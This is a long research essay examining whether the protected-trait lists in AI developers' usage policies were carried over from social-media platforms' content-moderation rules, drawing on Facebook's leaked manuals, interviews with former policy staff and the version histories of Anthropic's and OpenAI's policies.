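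OpenAI has also reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. According to The Next Web (2026), it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, lost its AGI Readiness team that October and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. As far as is known, none of these teams wrote usage policy. But if the policy staff changed as often, the people who now maintain the rules may not know why a predecessor chose particular wording, like the lawyers who could not explain the pari passu clause.

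### Why people left the platforms

AI developers were building their policy teams while platforms were cutting theirs. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that roughly 5,000 of the company's 7,500 employees had gone by early January 2023. That month Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore. Unnamed sources said the cuts affected the trust and safety team and the unit handling hate speech and harassment. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, confirmed that several people had lost their jobs but denied that the cuts targeted some of those areas.

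Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, also laid off some trust and safety staff, and Microsoft cut a team that worked on ethical AI products, according to ABC17 News' *'It's an especially bad time'*. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* counts more than 40,000 layoffs across Meta, X (formerly Twitter) and Google. That figure covers employees of every kind, so it greatly overstates how many content-policy specialists were looking for work. More usefully, the centre also reports that X dismissed 80% of its trust and safety engineers and that Google laid off a third of a unit that worked against misinformation and radicalisation.

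Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes further layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and new exceptions in Meta's speech rules that permitted hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people. Some staff resigned or stopped making an effort. Others told Platformer that their daily work had hardly changed, apart from building age checks and other systems to comply with new laws. Someone who left Meta after these changes would know a different hate-speech rule from the one Willner knew in 2013, and might have more experience of adapting rules to laws.

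The dates give little support for the idea that layoffs pushed these people into AI. Willner left Airbnb in 2021, before Musk bought Twitter. Rao left Google in August 2023, during the period of cuts, but he started at Anthropic the next month, and no source here suggests that Google had laid him off. Buckley and Fishman had already left the platforms for other employers. Sanderford and Linthicum came from TikTok, which none of these accounts of layoffs mentions, and nobody named in this section came from Twitter.

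People who have explained their moves mostly describe what attracted them to the new job. Orr cited Anthropic's mission and his worry about increasingly powerful AI. Buckley pointed to OpenAI's existing work on child safety, including parental controls. OpenAI approached Yager, who hesitated because she suspected the job might be a branding exercise. New employees have reason to sound enthusiastic, so these statements don't rule out that they also had reasons to leave their old jobs. Layoffs may have mattered more for junior specialists, whose moves don't make the news.

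### Which earlier jobs involved a list of traits

Former platform employees could have brought a list of protected characteristics to an AI developer only if they had worked with one. The biographies rarely mention such lists, so the last column of this table is inferred from each person's duties.

| Person | Earlier work at platforms | Contact with a list of traits |
|---|---|---|
| Willner | Facebook's first content policies; Airbnb's community policies | Very likely at Facebook, probable at Airbnb |
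| Fishman | Terrorism, dangerous organisations and content policy at Facebook | Probable |
| Mearn | Clubhouse's policies; dangerous content, medical misinformation and monetisation at YouTube | Probable, mainly at Clubhouse |
| Buckley | Child safety at Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google; livestream enforcement at YouTube | Possible through enforcement |
| Rao | Detection and compliance reporting at YouTube; safety systems at Airbnb | Possible through enforcement |
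| Sanderford | Integrity and authenticity policy at TikTok | Outside her documented duties |
| Linthicum | Mental health policy at TikTok | Outside their documented duties |
| Beiermeister | A product job at Meta | None documented |

Of the eight, only Willner had documented duties that would almost have required him to write a rule on hate. He wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies, which had to deal with abuse of groups of people. He probably encountered a second list of protected groups at Airbnb, since a marketplace where hosts choose their guests also needs a rule on discrimination.

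Fishman's team decided which organisations were too dangerous for Facebook. It had to consider groups organised around hatred of a race or religion, so it would have needed some definition of such traits, but he probably applied the list of traits more than he edited it. Mearn built out all of Clubhouse's policies, presumably including one on hate, but her job at Anthropic is enforcement.

The blank cases are not conclusive, because Sanderford and Linthicum worked beside colleagues who handled hate speech at TikTok and could have remembered the list or known whom to ask. Almost any former platform employee could have done the same, so this possibility adds little to the case for any particular person.

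On this evidence, there is a serious possibility that staff from social-media platforms brought policy wording to OpenAI between 2021 and 2023. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Several of its leaders came from platforms, but none has a documented record of drafting rules on hate, and nothing in their careers connects them to the word "caste".

### Why there is no count

No one appears to have published a count of people who have moved from platform policy teams to AI developers. The closest figure to a denominator is the Trust & Safety Professional Association's estimate, cited in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide. The estimate includes operations, compliance, product, research and engineering staff, and most of them have probably never drafted a rule.

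Even an accurate total would show only how common the move is among trust and safety workers, not what share of AI policy staff came from platforms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people had moved from platforms to the policy teams of AI developers, and that those teams employed 80 people altogether. The 50 would be at most 0.05% of the trust and safety profession but 62.5% of the AI policy staff. The second percentage matters for the wording of usage policies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people the policy teams employ.

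Willner, Beiermeister, Buckley, Fishman, Sanderford and Linthicum all led usage-policy work, or part of it, at OpenAI or Anthropic, and five of the six had earlier worked on content policy at a platform. That proportion can't be applied to the teams as a whole, where it is probably lower. Senior people have conference biographies and attract news coverage when they change jobs, especially if their former employer is famous. A junior drafter who came from a university or a charity would leave almost no public trace.

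A useful count would include everyone who drafted or approved usage rules at each developer, including lawyers, consultants and people who had not worked at platforms. It would record what each person did in earlier jobs, because listing only "Meta" would not distinguish Beiermeister's work there from Fishman's. It would also record the months when each person started and left, so that these could be compared with the dates when the text changed. If drafters without platform experience wrote the same lists as drafters with it, the hiring of former moderators would explain very little of the wording.

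Professional networking profiles could supply some of these career records, but people write their own entries and often describe a job in one line. Profiles also miss contacts people make without changing employers, such as through the trade association. The association was founded in 2020 and has held an annual conference, TrustCon, since 2022, and its executive director, Charlotte Willner, built Facebook's first safety operations team, according to Platformer.

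## Interviews and leaked documents: what the people who drafted the lists have said

Before late 2008, Charlotte Willner's training as a Facebook moderator consisted mostly of being told to take down posts that made her feel bad. She and her future husband, Dave Willner, described those years to Kate Klonick, then a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School. Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) combines interviews with former Facebook and YouTube staff with leaked instructions for moderators.

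Facebook's first list of content for moderators to delete was about a page long and included Hitler and naked people. Dave Willner thought nothing on the page was wrong, but he recalled that "there was no explicit framework for why those things were on the list".

### From standards to rules

In legal terms, the page contained standards rather than rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. People can adapt a standard to each case, but two people may apply it differently. A rule is easier to apply consistently, but it covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

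Facebook's standards were workable while most of its moderators were recent graduates in California who resembled its users. The company then opened an office in Dublin in January 2009, began to outsource moderation, and set up another team in Hyderabad, India. Willner told Klonick that forty college students instructed to "delete all racist speech" would not agree on what was racist. He replaced such value judgements with things a moderator could observe, and called the work a form of technical writing. For example, a company can usefully tell moderators to delete photographs of orange hats, but not photographs of ugly clothes. His first draft, mostly written in 2009, was about 15,000 words long.

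Facebook had a practical reason to want a fixed list of protected characteristics, wherever the individual traits came from. Moderators may disagree about whether a post is racist, but they can more easily check whether it attacks people for their race or religion.

Jud Hoffman, the lawyer who led Facebook's policy team, found hate speech the hardest subject to write rules for. A complete ban on the N-word could have been insensitive to African Americans, but Facebook also wanted to stop people from using it as abuse. By 2012 the team had settled much of the problem by letting users attack institutions, including countries and religions, but not the people who belonged to them. Under this rule, "I hate Islam" stayed up and "I hate Muslims" came down. That year the video *Innocence of Muslims* provoked violence abroad. Hoffman, Willner and their colleagues watched it, found no statement against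 Muslims that broke the rule, and left it on the site.

The team's instructions to one group of reviewers in India listed observable signs that a picture was too sexual, but also included a standard, telling them to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman said, the reviewers were removing pictures of open-mouth kissing.

YouTube went through a similar change under Nicole Wong, a First Amendment lawyer who joined Google in 2004 and took charge of YouTube's content policies after Google bought it in October 2006. In mid-2006, a team of ten reviewers had a one-page list covering topics such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. That autumn, the reviewers, Wong, other lawyers and policy executives helped turn it into a six-page booklet. By 2011, a long list of rules and exceptions had largely replaced the early standards.

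Some of the exceptions came from mistakes. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell. After it learned that an Egyptian human rights activist had posted the video to expose police abuse, Wong's team restored it and wrote another exception to the rule on violence. The booklet had so many contributors and revisions that even someone with the whole text would struggle to attribute a phrase to one drafter.

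Facebook wrote its internal rules before its public ones. Willner's text informed the Community Standards that Hoffman was responsible for publishing, so some of the public wording came from the internal rulebook.

### What the drafters took from the law

Klonick concludes that American lawyers well versed in free-speech law oversaw the development of content policy at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Wong and Hoffman fit that description, as does Alexander Macgillivray, Twitter's general counsel from 2009. At Facebook, a lawyer supervised the rules, but Willner, who had risen through user support and moderation, wrote most of the first draft.

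American courts have read the First Amendment as protecting much of the speech that Facebook removed, so the list of traits could not have come from it. Hoffman told Klonick that the team consciously avoided adopting American free-speech law wholesale and tried to focus on the company's mission.

He told reporters from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that the team also relied on John Stuart Mill's principle that power may be used against a person's will only to prevent harm to others (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*). The principle led to Facebook's rule on credible threats. Under the test Hoffman's team developed, Facebook removed a post if it specified three of four details: time, place, method and target.

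Hoffman said physical harm proved too narrow a test, "so we started exploring how free expression societies deal with this". This is the closest he comes in either account to naming a source for the rules on hate, and he names no country or statute. If the team read other countries' hate speech laws, it would presumably have found lists of protected groups in them, and some of Facebook's protected traits would then have a legal source. But "exploring" could equally mean talking to an academic.

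Klonick sees a more specific influence in a leaked manual for Facebook's moderators, whose heading "Protected Categories" she compares with the protected classes of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. This is her own inference, and she quotes no drafter to support it. By her summary, the Act outlaws discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The manual includes all of these except colour, and adds ethnicity, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. The idea of protected categories may well come from American law, but at most four of the manual's nine traits could have come from the 1964 Act.

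Some protection for groups probably existed before Willner wrote anything. Chris Kelly, who joined Facebook in 2005 and became its first general counsel, told Angwin and Grassegger about an internal debate over Holocaust denial. The company decided to allow it but reaffirmed a ban on "group-based bias", which included anti-Semitism. Kelly gave no date for the debate, so it could have overlapped with Willner's first years. Still, his account suggests a lawyer had a part in the rule before the long rulebook existed.

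Platforms also exchanged ideas at meetings, where policy staff could learn a competitor's approach directly. In April 2012, Stanford Law School hosted about two dozen people to discuss online hate speech. Klonick estimates from later signatures that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were among the companies represented. A working group continued the discussions, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the resulting best practices in September 2014.

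### The list in the leaked documents

The manual that Klonick analysed came from a moderator at oDesk, an outsourcing company that worked for Facebook, and became public in February 2012. It was oDesk's own approximation of Facebook's rules. Klonick names nine protected categories in it: race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Willner left Facebook in 2013, so the manual is the closest available record of the list he would have known when he left.

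The internal documents ProPublica reviewed in 2017 listed the same traits but combined disability and disease as "serious disability/disease". The list had apparently changed very little in the four years after Willner's departure. Angwin and Grassegger give the traits in a different order from Klonick, but that is no evidence that Facebook reordered them, because writers often rearrange a list to suit a sentence.

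Facebook deleted slurs, curses, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only if they targeted a protected category. A group had full protection only if every trait that defined it was protected, so users had more freedom to attack a subset, which combined a protected trait with an unprotected one.

On one training slide, Facebook asked reviewers which group it protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were both on its list of protected categories, but age and driving were not. The table applies the same test to these groups and two others, first with the 2017 list and then with age added as a full category.

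| Group attacked | Defining traits | Under the mid-2017 list | With age added |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race and sex | Protected | Protected |
| Black children | Race and age | Subset | Protected |
| Female drivers | Sex and driving | Subset | Subset |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion and radicalisation | Subset | Subset |
| Poor children | Age and poverty | Neither trait listed | Subset |

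The rule could protect a large group but not a smaller group within it. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for killing "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because it targeted only some Muslims. When Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people were racist, Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, told ProPublica that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes". She attributed this to applying one set of policies to a global community whose members disagreed about what was acceptable. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that the rules were colour-blind and would protect those who needed it least. Bickert defends consistency, but this does not answer Citron's objection, because a consistent rule could also have protected black children.

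A person familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that Facebook had left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech. If this is accurate, the drafters chose the rule's logic deliberately. The account comes from one anonymous source and doesn't explain why they chose those nine traits.

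Facebook's rules on migrants are better evidence of deliberate drafting. After large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, Facebook gave migrants a "quasi-protected" status. It removed calls for violence against them and dehumanising generalisations about them, but not calls to exclude them. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". These rules are hard to explain as copying, because someone responded to a particular event and decided how much protection to add.

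The distinction between "filthy" and "filth" could serve as a tracer in policies written before June 2017, when ProPublica made it public.

### How Facebook's rule has changed since 2017

According to ProPublica's follow-up later that year, *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, Facebook added age to its protected characteristics in response to the June article. ProPublica had an interest in claiming credit, but the explanation is plausible because the change came within months. Twitter had already included age in 2015, when it banned promoting violence against people on the basis of nine traits. That rule followed widespread criticism of the company over the harassment of women in the games industry. Facebook's drafters could therefore have consulted Twitter's public list when they responded to the article.

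Other kinds of subsets remained unprotected, and ProPublica gave the examples of poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers. Reviewers also didn't always follow the written rule. ProPublica sent Facebook 49 disputed decisions, and Facebook defended 19 and admitted a mistake in 22. Those cases came from users who already thought Facebook had erred, so they don't give an overall error rate, but they suggest that a former reviewer might remember a practice that differed from the written rule.

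Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since narrowed the protection for age. The newer version of the rule, *Hateful conduct*, protects age only "when referenced along with another protected characteristic", so it now covers an attack on black children but not one on children in general. Meta still gives migrants partial protection and still distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on "concepts or institutions", as Hoffman and Willner's team did in 2012.

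Meta's list also includes caste, which Angwin and Grassegger did not find among the protected categories in 2017. Facebook probably added the word at least four years after Willner left. If a former Facebook employee brought "caste" to Anthropic, that person probably worked at Facebook more recently than he did.

An earlier version of Meta's policy banned "hate speech" and explained that such speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence. The later "hateful conduct" version has a shorter rationale without that explanation, but it lists the same ten traits in the same order. A published rationale may therefore be little help in explaining why anyone first chose the traits.

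### How far to trust these accounts

Klonick's study and ProPublica's article both draw on Wong, Willner and Hoffman, and ProPublica also consulted Klonick, so the two accounts are not fully independent. When they agree, it may be because the same person told both the same story. The leaked documents are a better check because they were written for moderators rather than for an interviewer.

The accounts also differ in small ways. Klonick gives 15,000 words as the length of Willner's first draft in 2009, while Angwin and Grassegger give the same figure for the rulebook he had overseen by the time he left in 2013. Klonick dates Willner's move into specialised moderation to November 2009 in one passage and the formation of his group to late 2008 in another. Charlotte Willner remembered that the old guidance was about feeling bad "in your gut", while her husband remembered a final line about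 anything else that made a moderator uncomfortable.

This matters because tracing a list depends on exact words and dates, and these witnesses are most reliable on the gist. It would matter little in a general history of moderation.

Willner gave another version of the India story in a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard (*Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, 2024). He said reviewers had wrongly removed pictures of people kissing and holding hands, whereas Hoffman had mentioned only kissing. In the transcript, Willner also dates a dispute over a famous photograph of a napalm attack to 2014, while Klonick places it in September 2016. Software produced the transcript, which has many obvious errors, so the mistake may not be his.

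Willner himself gave a reason to be careful with memory. He said moderators read the rules once, use them a few times, and then work from an approximate version in their heads. Someone who has made a thousand decisions in a day almost certainly can't explain a particular one the next day. People who spend months drafting a rule should remember it better than moderators do. But a former moderator who later drafts an AI policy might well reproduce the approximate version, with a trait missing or a familiar word replaced.

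People describing their own work may also make it sound more orderly than it was. A former executive speaking to a legal scholar has reason to emphasise Mill's harm principle, which is a more respectable source than a hastily typed list. The research on bond contracts found that lawyers could sincerely give a wrong account of where a clause came from. Credit is hard to assign, too. Stanford University describes Willner as the author of Facebook's first systematic policies, but Hoffman was his boss, and five others worked with them. One of those colleagues might have proposed the traits.

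Confidentiality affects who speaks and what they discuss. In 2018 no major platform had published its full internal guidelines, and the person who explained the rule on subsets declined to be named. Wong, Willner and Hoffman had all left the companies whose rules they described, while Bickert still worked at Facebook and spoke on its behalf. As a result, the testimony is fairly detailed for 2006 to 2013 but includes very little about later changes, such as who proposed adding caste.

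### What OpenAI's policy staff have discussed

Willner, who had a platform background, and Todor Markov, a researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4, appeared on the Integrity Institute podcast episode *GPT4* while they were both at OpenAI. The topics listed in its description include moderating ChatGPT, testing GPT-4 before release, and overlaps between platform work and AI work. According to its disclaimer, the participants' views are only their own.

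Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at OpenAI, discussed the design of AI policies in August 2025 on *Values in AI*, a podcast episode from the legal publisher Lawfare. The topics in both descriptions are general, such as how to moderate a model or how to balance innovation with responsibility, and neither mentions protected characteristics.

Willner's 2024 talk, which he gave eight months after announcing his departure from OpenAI, is more informative about what a platform career contributes. He argued that the techniques for controlling AI models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation. In reinforcement learning, a developer collects prompts and answers, has people or another model judge which answers are desirable, and trains the model to behave more like those. Judging the answers is the same kind of task as sorting posts.

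Willner thinks people do this badly even when they have training and agree on the aim. He recalled that at Facebook, twelve full-time employees who had worked on child sexual abuse material for a year classified examples of it independently and agreed only about 40% of the time. If the people judging a model's answers are equally inconsistent, the developer will train the model on inconsistent judgements. A former platform employee would be useful to an AI developer just for knowing how to write criteria that different people apply in the same way, a skill that platforms taught.

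Willner's remarks describe a method, which staff can bring to a new company without bringing a list. Someone from Facebook could teach colleagues at OpenAI to replace "racist" with observable traits, and those colleagues could then take the traits from a statute or come up with their own. The remarks make it quite likely that ways of working moved from platforms to AI developers, but they don't establish that any wording did. They also don't show whether other drafters at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have explained their lists in public.

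Willner also said that debates about moderation give too much attention to values. He compared these debates to a nuclear power station's board spending its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone can have an opinion about colours and few understand reactor safety. He sees sorting content accurately as the difficult part. A drafter who holds this view might accept a conventional list of traits without much argument and concentrate on defining them. The company would then have few recorded reasons for the list, even if it had thought hard about its rules.

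### Why a chatbot needs different rules

Some of the problems that shaped Facebook's list are less serious for a chatbot. Facebook relied heavily on complaints, and its users were reporting more than a million items a day by the time of Klonick's study. When a person uses ChatGPT alone, nobody else is there to take offense and report the conversation. The developer has to detect abuse itself, but because its model writes half of the exchange, it can also train the model not to produce abuse.

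Facebook also needed a single rule for all countries because its users shared the same spaces. Willner gave Klonick the example of a Turkish user who reports a Greek user for insulting Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Facebook would have to decide which country's rules should apply. A private conversation with a chatbot seldom raises that question, so a developer could more easily vary its rules by country.

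Social-media moderators and AI developers also see different context. In his 2024 talk, Willner asked whether calling someone an elephant means they are old, grey, fat, wise or Republican. A moderator who sees only the post can't know. An AI developer can often examine the whole conversation, but can't see what the user does with the answer.

These contrasts follow from how the two products work, not from drafters' explanations of their choices. They suggest that an AI developer has less need for a fixed list that thousands of outsourced reviewers can apply to isolated posts. Anthropic's rule on discrimination lets a reviewer add traits to the eight it names. Willner spent his early years at Facebook removing that kind of discretion. If Anthropic's drafters borrowed these traits from a platform, they did not keep the closed list that Facebook's reviewers had to apply in 2017.

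## Version histories: how each AI developer's list changed, and who was there at the time

Anthropic added caste and disability to its published list of traits in a revision posted on 8 October 2026 and effective 12 November. Its earlier texts are still available, so readers can date its changes fairly closely. Changes at OpenAI and Google are harder to follow because neither company's current policy lists any traits.

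### How Anthropic's six traits became eight

The earliest version cited here, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), took effect on 15 September 2023. It prohibited users from encouraging hate speech or discriminatory practices that could harm people because of their "race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation, or any other identifying trait", a phrase that left the list open-ended.

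The table compares this text with the three that followed.

| Element of the rule | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, religion | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Nationality | Named | Named | Replaced | Absent |
| National origin | Absent | Absent | Added | Named |
| Gender, sexual orientation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Caste | Absent | Absent | Absent | Added |
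| Disability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Added |
| "or any other identifying trait" | Present | Present | Present | Dropped |
| Words before the traits | "such as" | "such as" | "such as" | "including" |
| What users must not do | Encourage hate speech or discriminatory practices | Promote discriminatory practices or behaviours | Promote discriminatory practices or behaviours | Engage in or promote discriminatory practices or behaviours |

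The September 2023 text may not have been Anthropic's first Acceptable Use Policy. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), in force from 6 September, already required users to acknowledge one. Either an older policy existed or Anthropic had posted the new one in advance.

Anthropic's policy may have had another version, judging by text on the website of Olympia, a small AI vendor. Olympia's policy repeats Anthropic's clause on hate word for word, including the six traits and the closing phrase. It also repeats the section heading and the item before the clause. But where Anthropic's September 2023 text has an item on threatening or inciting violence, Olympia's has "Further violent extremism". Olympia may have written that item itself or copied a version of Anthropic's policy that is now hard to find. Either way, Olympia could have taken the list from Anthropic's public page without hiring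 anyone from the company.

In June 2024 Anthropic rewrote the sentence around the list but kept the six traits and the closing phrase in the same order. It changed "encourage" to "promote" and "communities" to "groups", and removed the condition about harm. It also removed the mention of hate speech from the clause, though a separate item forbade inciting or promoting "hateful behavior". The drafters seem to have treated the traits and closing phrase as a block. They may have reviewed the traits and been satisfied with them, but nothing in the text shows this.

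### "National origin"

"National origin" probably replaced "nationality" in September 2025. *Prohibition on Incitement of Violence and Hateful Behavior*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows the clause as it stood on 6 March 2026. That version has "national origin" but keeps the old closing phrase. ConductAtlas describes the document as the version effective in September 2025.

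Anthropic probably added "national origin" in a scheduled revision in September 2025, but it could have done so in an unannounced edit some months earlier or later, since it has published different texts under the same date. Two archived copies of its policy both give 6 June 2024 as the effective date, but only one includes a paragraph on contracts with government customers. The rule on discrimination is identical in both.

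Nationality usually means citizenship, while national origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from. An American citizen born in India has American nationality and Indian national origin, so an attack on her for coming from India would fit the newer wording better.

"National origin" is a term from American civil rights law, but it was also in the manual for Facebook moderators that leaked in 2012, so either a lawyer or a former platform employee could have proposed it. Another change in the same section makes a lawyer more likely. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade users to "Depict support" for violent extremist organisations. By March 2026 it had changed the wording to "Provide material support", which ConductAtlas connects with US federal statutes on terrorism.

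One short section gained two American legal terms between June 2024 and March 2026, probably at the same time. A policy specialist who knew some law could have made both changes, but legal review is a simpler explanation than a new hire from Facebook.

### Caste, disability and the lost closing phrase

The November 2026 changes look more like deliberate drafting. Caste and disability come at the end, after the older traits, which are still in their old order. Replacing the list with another company's would probably have changed that order. A drafter could still have borrowed just the word "caste" from another list.

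Adding caste and disability did not extend the rule to new groups, since both are surely identifying traits, which the old closing phrase already covered. Someone may have asked which traits the phrase was meant to cover and decided to name the most important ones, which would explain why the same revision removed the phrase and added the two words. Or a lawyer may have wanted the vague phrase removed, and a policy specialist may have separately wanted the new traits added.

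The list is still open without the phrase, because Anthropic now introduces the eight traits with "protected attributes, including". But the test for an unnamed trait is stricter, because the trait now has to be a protected attribute, a term the rule does not define. Under the old wording, a reviewer could have treated a regional accent or support for a football club as an identifying trait. Under the new wording, age would presumably qualify, because many discrimination laws protect it, but support for a football club presumably would not.

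The revision also forbade users to "engage in" discrimination as well as to promote it. The new wording covers businesses that use Claude to make decisions, such as a landlord who uses it to turn away tenants of a particular caste but never promotes discrimination.

Earlier changes to the policy help explain why Anthropic might have wanted this wording. In 2023 it prohibited businesses from using its tools for automated decisions about employment, housing and credit, so it had little need for a separate rule on discriminatory hiring. In June 2024 it began allowing these uses as long as a qualified professional reviewed the decision and the business disclosed its use of AI. A customer who met those conditions might still discriminate.

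That problem would give a drafter a good reason to add "engage in", but Anthropic didn't add it for more than two years, which weakens the explanation. Still, the clause has moved steadily away from hate speech, a concern of social-media platforms, and now reads more like a rule for employers and landlords.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained several of its changes in October 2026. According to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), the company made its weapons rule more detailed because people had tried to use its models to produce weapons instructions and control software. The same revision banned sustained and pointless cruelty towards the models. That ban built on an August 2025 feature that let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats.

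The new section on deceptive campaigns also followed misuse of Claude. RBC-Ukraine's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude*, citing Anthropic, reports that state media, propaganda organisations and private firms had used Claude to run networks of bots and fake news sites. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised messages to voters so that campaigners could, for example, prepare voting information in several languages.

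Neither RBC-Ukraine nor Business Today mentions caste, disability or any other change to the discrimination rule. This is weak evidence that no particular incident prompted the two additions, since Anthropic was willing to describe incidents behind other changes. But Anthropic may have given a reason that the journalists left out, because two extra words affect few customers and the ban on cruelty to a chatbot is a more natural lead.

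"National origin" has no recorded explanation either. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes the September 2025 revision to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. "National origin" is a legal term, so regulatory developments could explain it, but the description is too general to tell. Anthropic also called its account a summary of "some of the changes", so a small edit could have gone unannounced.

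Automated summaries are even less reliable. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* summarises the November 2026 revision in model-generated text that, according to its label, no person read. The summary covers the new three-part structure, a programme for cybersecurity researchers and the wording on enforcement, but leaves out the traits, and so the addition of "caste". It also presents the prohibition on weapons development as new, although Anthropic had forbidden users to design weapons since at least September 2023.

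### Two lists in the same policy that probably came from law

The June 2024 text also gained two lists of traits outside the rule on hate. One is in a ban on using biometric data, such as face scans, to sort people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The other is in a ban on exploiting people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

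Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which applies to customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, has nearly the same two rules. It forbids exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, such as age, disability or socio-economic situation. Its biometric rule starts with race, political opinions and trade union membership, in the same order as Anthropic's. Both lists closely resemble prohibitions in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024.

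Trade union membership is an unusual item for an American technology company to list, and two companies are unlikely to have both put it third by chance. The best explanation is therefore that they drew on the same legal source, although one could also have consulted the other's page. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* presents the biometric rule, under the heading of privacy, as an extension of the company's existing ban on tracking people.

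In 2024, the six traits in the discrimination rule had none of these marks. They did not include political opinions or union membership, and they had not changed when the two legal-looking lists were added. The same policy mentioned disability in its section on fraud and abuse but not in its list of protected attributes. Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that a different specialist drafts nearly every section, so perhaps nobody compared the two. The mismatch over disability lasted until November 2026, and age is still only in the exploitation rule.

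### OpenAI before and after February 2022

OpenAI added a section called "Content guidelines" to its rules on 15 November 2021, three months before Willner became head of trust and safety. This is the earliest entry in OpenAI's changelog that suggests a rule on hateful content, so it is also the earliest likely place for a list of traits. The changelog doesn't give the section's wording, so we can't tell from it whether a list existed before Willner took the role in February 2022.

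Even if the list dates from November 2021, Willner could have worked on it, since he may already have been advising OpenAI as a consultant. But the employee who had joined in mid-2021 to work on safety policies for developers is at least as likely to have worked on it.

OpenAI's older rules, called "Use case guidelines", were mainly about types of application. The first changelog entry, from February 2021, clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. A reviewer who examined applications individually could reject a harmful one without a precise definition of hate, but such a definition became more useful once OpenAI started to judge content.

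The table sets the most relevant entries beside the policy staff who are known to have been there.

| Date | Change | Wording on hate | Known policy staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Clarified the ban on tweet and Instagram generators | Not in the changelog | Nobody named |
| November 2021 | Added "Content guidelines" | Not in the changelog | One employee from mid-2021; possibly Willner as a consultant |
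| October and November 2022 | Stopped approving and registering applications | Not in the changelog | Willner |
| February 2023 | Merged the use-case and content policies | "hateful, harassing, or violent content" | Willner |
| January 2024 | Made the rules clearer and more specific to each service | Not in the changelog | Nobody named |
| January 2025 | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws | Not in the changelog | Nobody named |
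| October 2025 | Adopted one set of rules for all products | "hate-based violence" | Beiermeister and Fuller |
| November 2026 | Revised the rules on children, high-stakes uses and model training | "hate-based violence" | Buckley, Fishman and Fuller, if they were still there |

Five of the 14 changelog entries date from Willner's 17 months as head of trust and safety, and those from autumn 2022 matter most for this question. In October OpenAI adopted what it called an "outcomes-based approach" and let developers launch without waiting for approval. In November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

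This made OpenAI's work more like that of a social-media platform, which lets people post first and looks for abuse afterwards. Willner had spent years building such a system at Facebook, so he may well have influenced the change. But OpenAI was also gaining customers, so individual approval would have become impractical whoever was in charge.

The February 2023 policy is the best test of whether Willner added a list of traits to OpenAI's public rules, because he had led the team for a year by then. The surviving third-party copy is probably faithful, since its changelog matches OpenAI's current one for all ten entries up to that date, apart from trivial differences. The policy's item on hate is "Generation of hateful, harassing, or violent content", and it lists no traits.

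The copy consists mostly of short headings and may be missing explanatory text below them, which could have included a list. Traits could also have been listed in the separate content policy that OpenAI merged into this document. Judging by the headings, though, the person best placed to bring Facebook's list to OpenAI left it out of the main rule. A list might also survive in the labels of OpenAI's free moderation tool, which the policy recommended to developers.

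A printout of OpenAI's October 2025 policy, on the documentation site of the data company Databricks, has the phrase "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", which OpenAI still uses. This is narrower than the February 2023 heading, because hateful material that involves no violence no longer has its own item. Some of it would still break the rule against threats, intimidation and harassment. Willner had left more than two years earlier, so the change is not evidence of what he brought.

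OpenAI avoids lists of traits elsewhere too. It forbids "inferring sensitive attributes", while Anthropic names the beliefs and affiliations that users may not infer from biometric data. OpenAI also forbids users to "exploit people's vulnerabilities", without Anthropic's references to age and disability. This consistency suggests a deliberate house style, especially since a single set of rules for every product favours general wording. The changelog records the aim of having one set, but no reason for leaving out the traits.

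### Google's shorter record

Google's current Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lists no traits in its rule on hate. Google said its December 2024 rewrite of the policy introduced no new policies.

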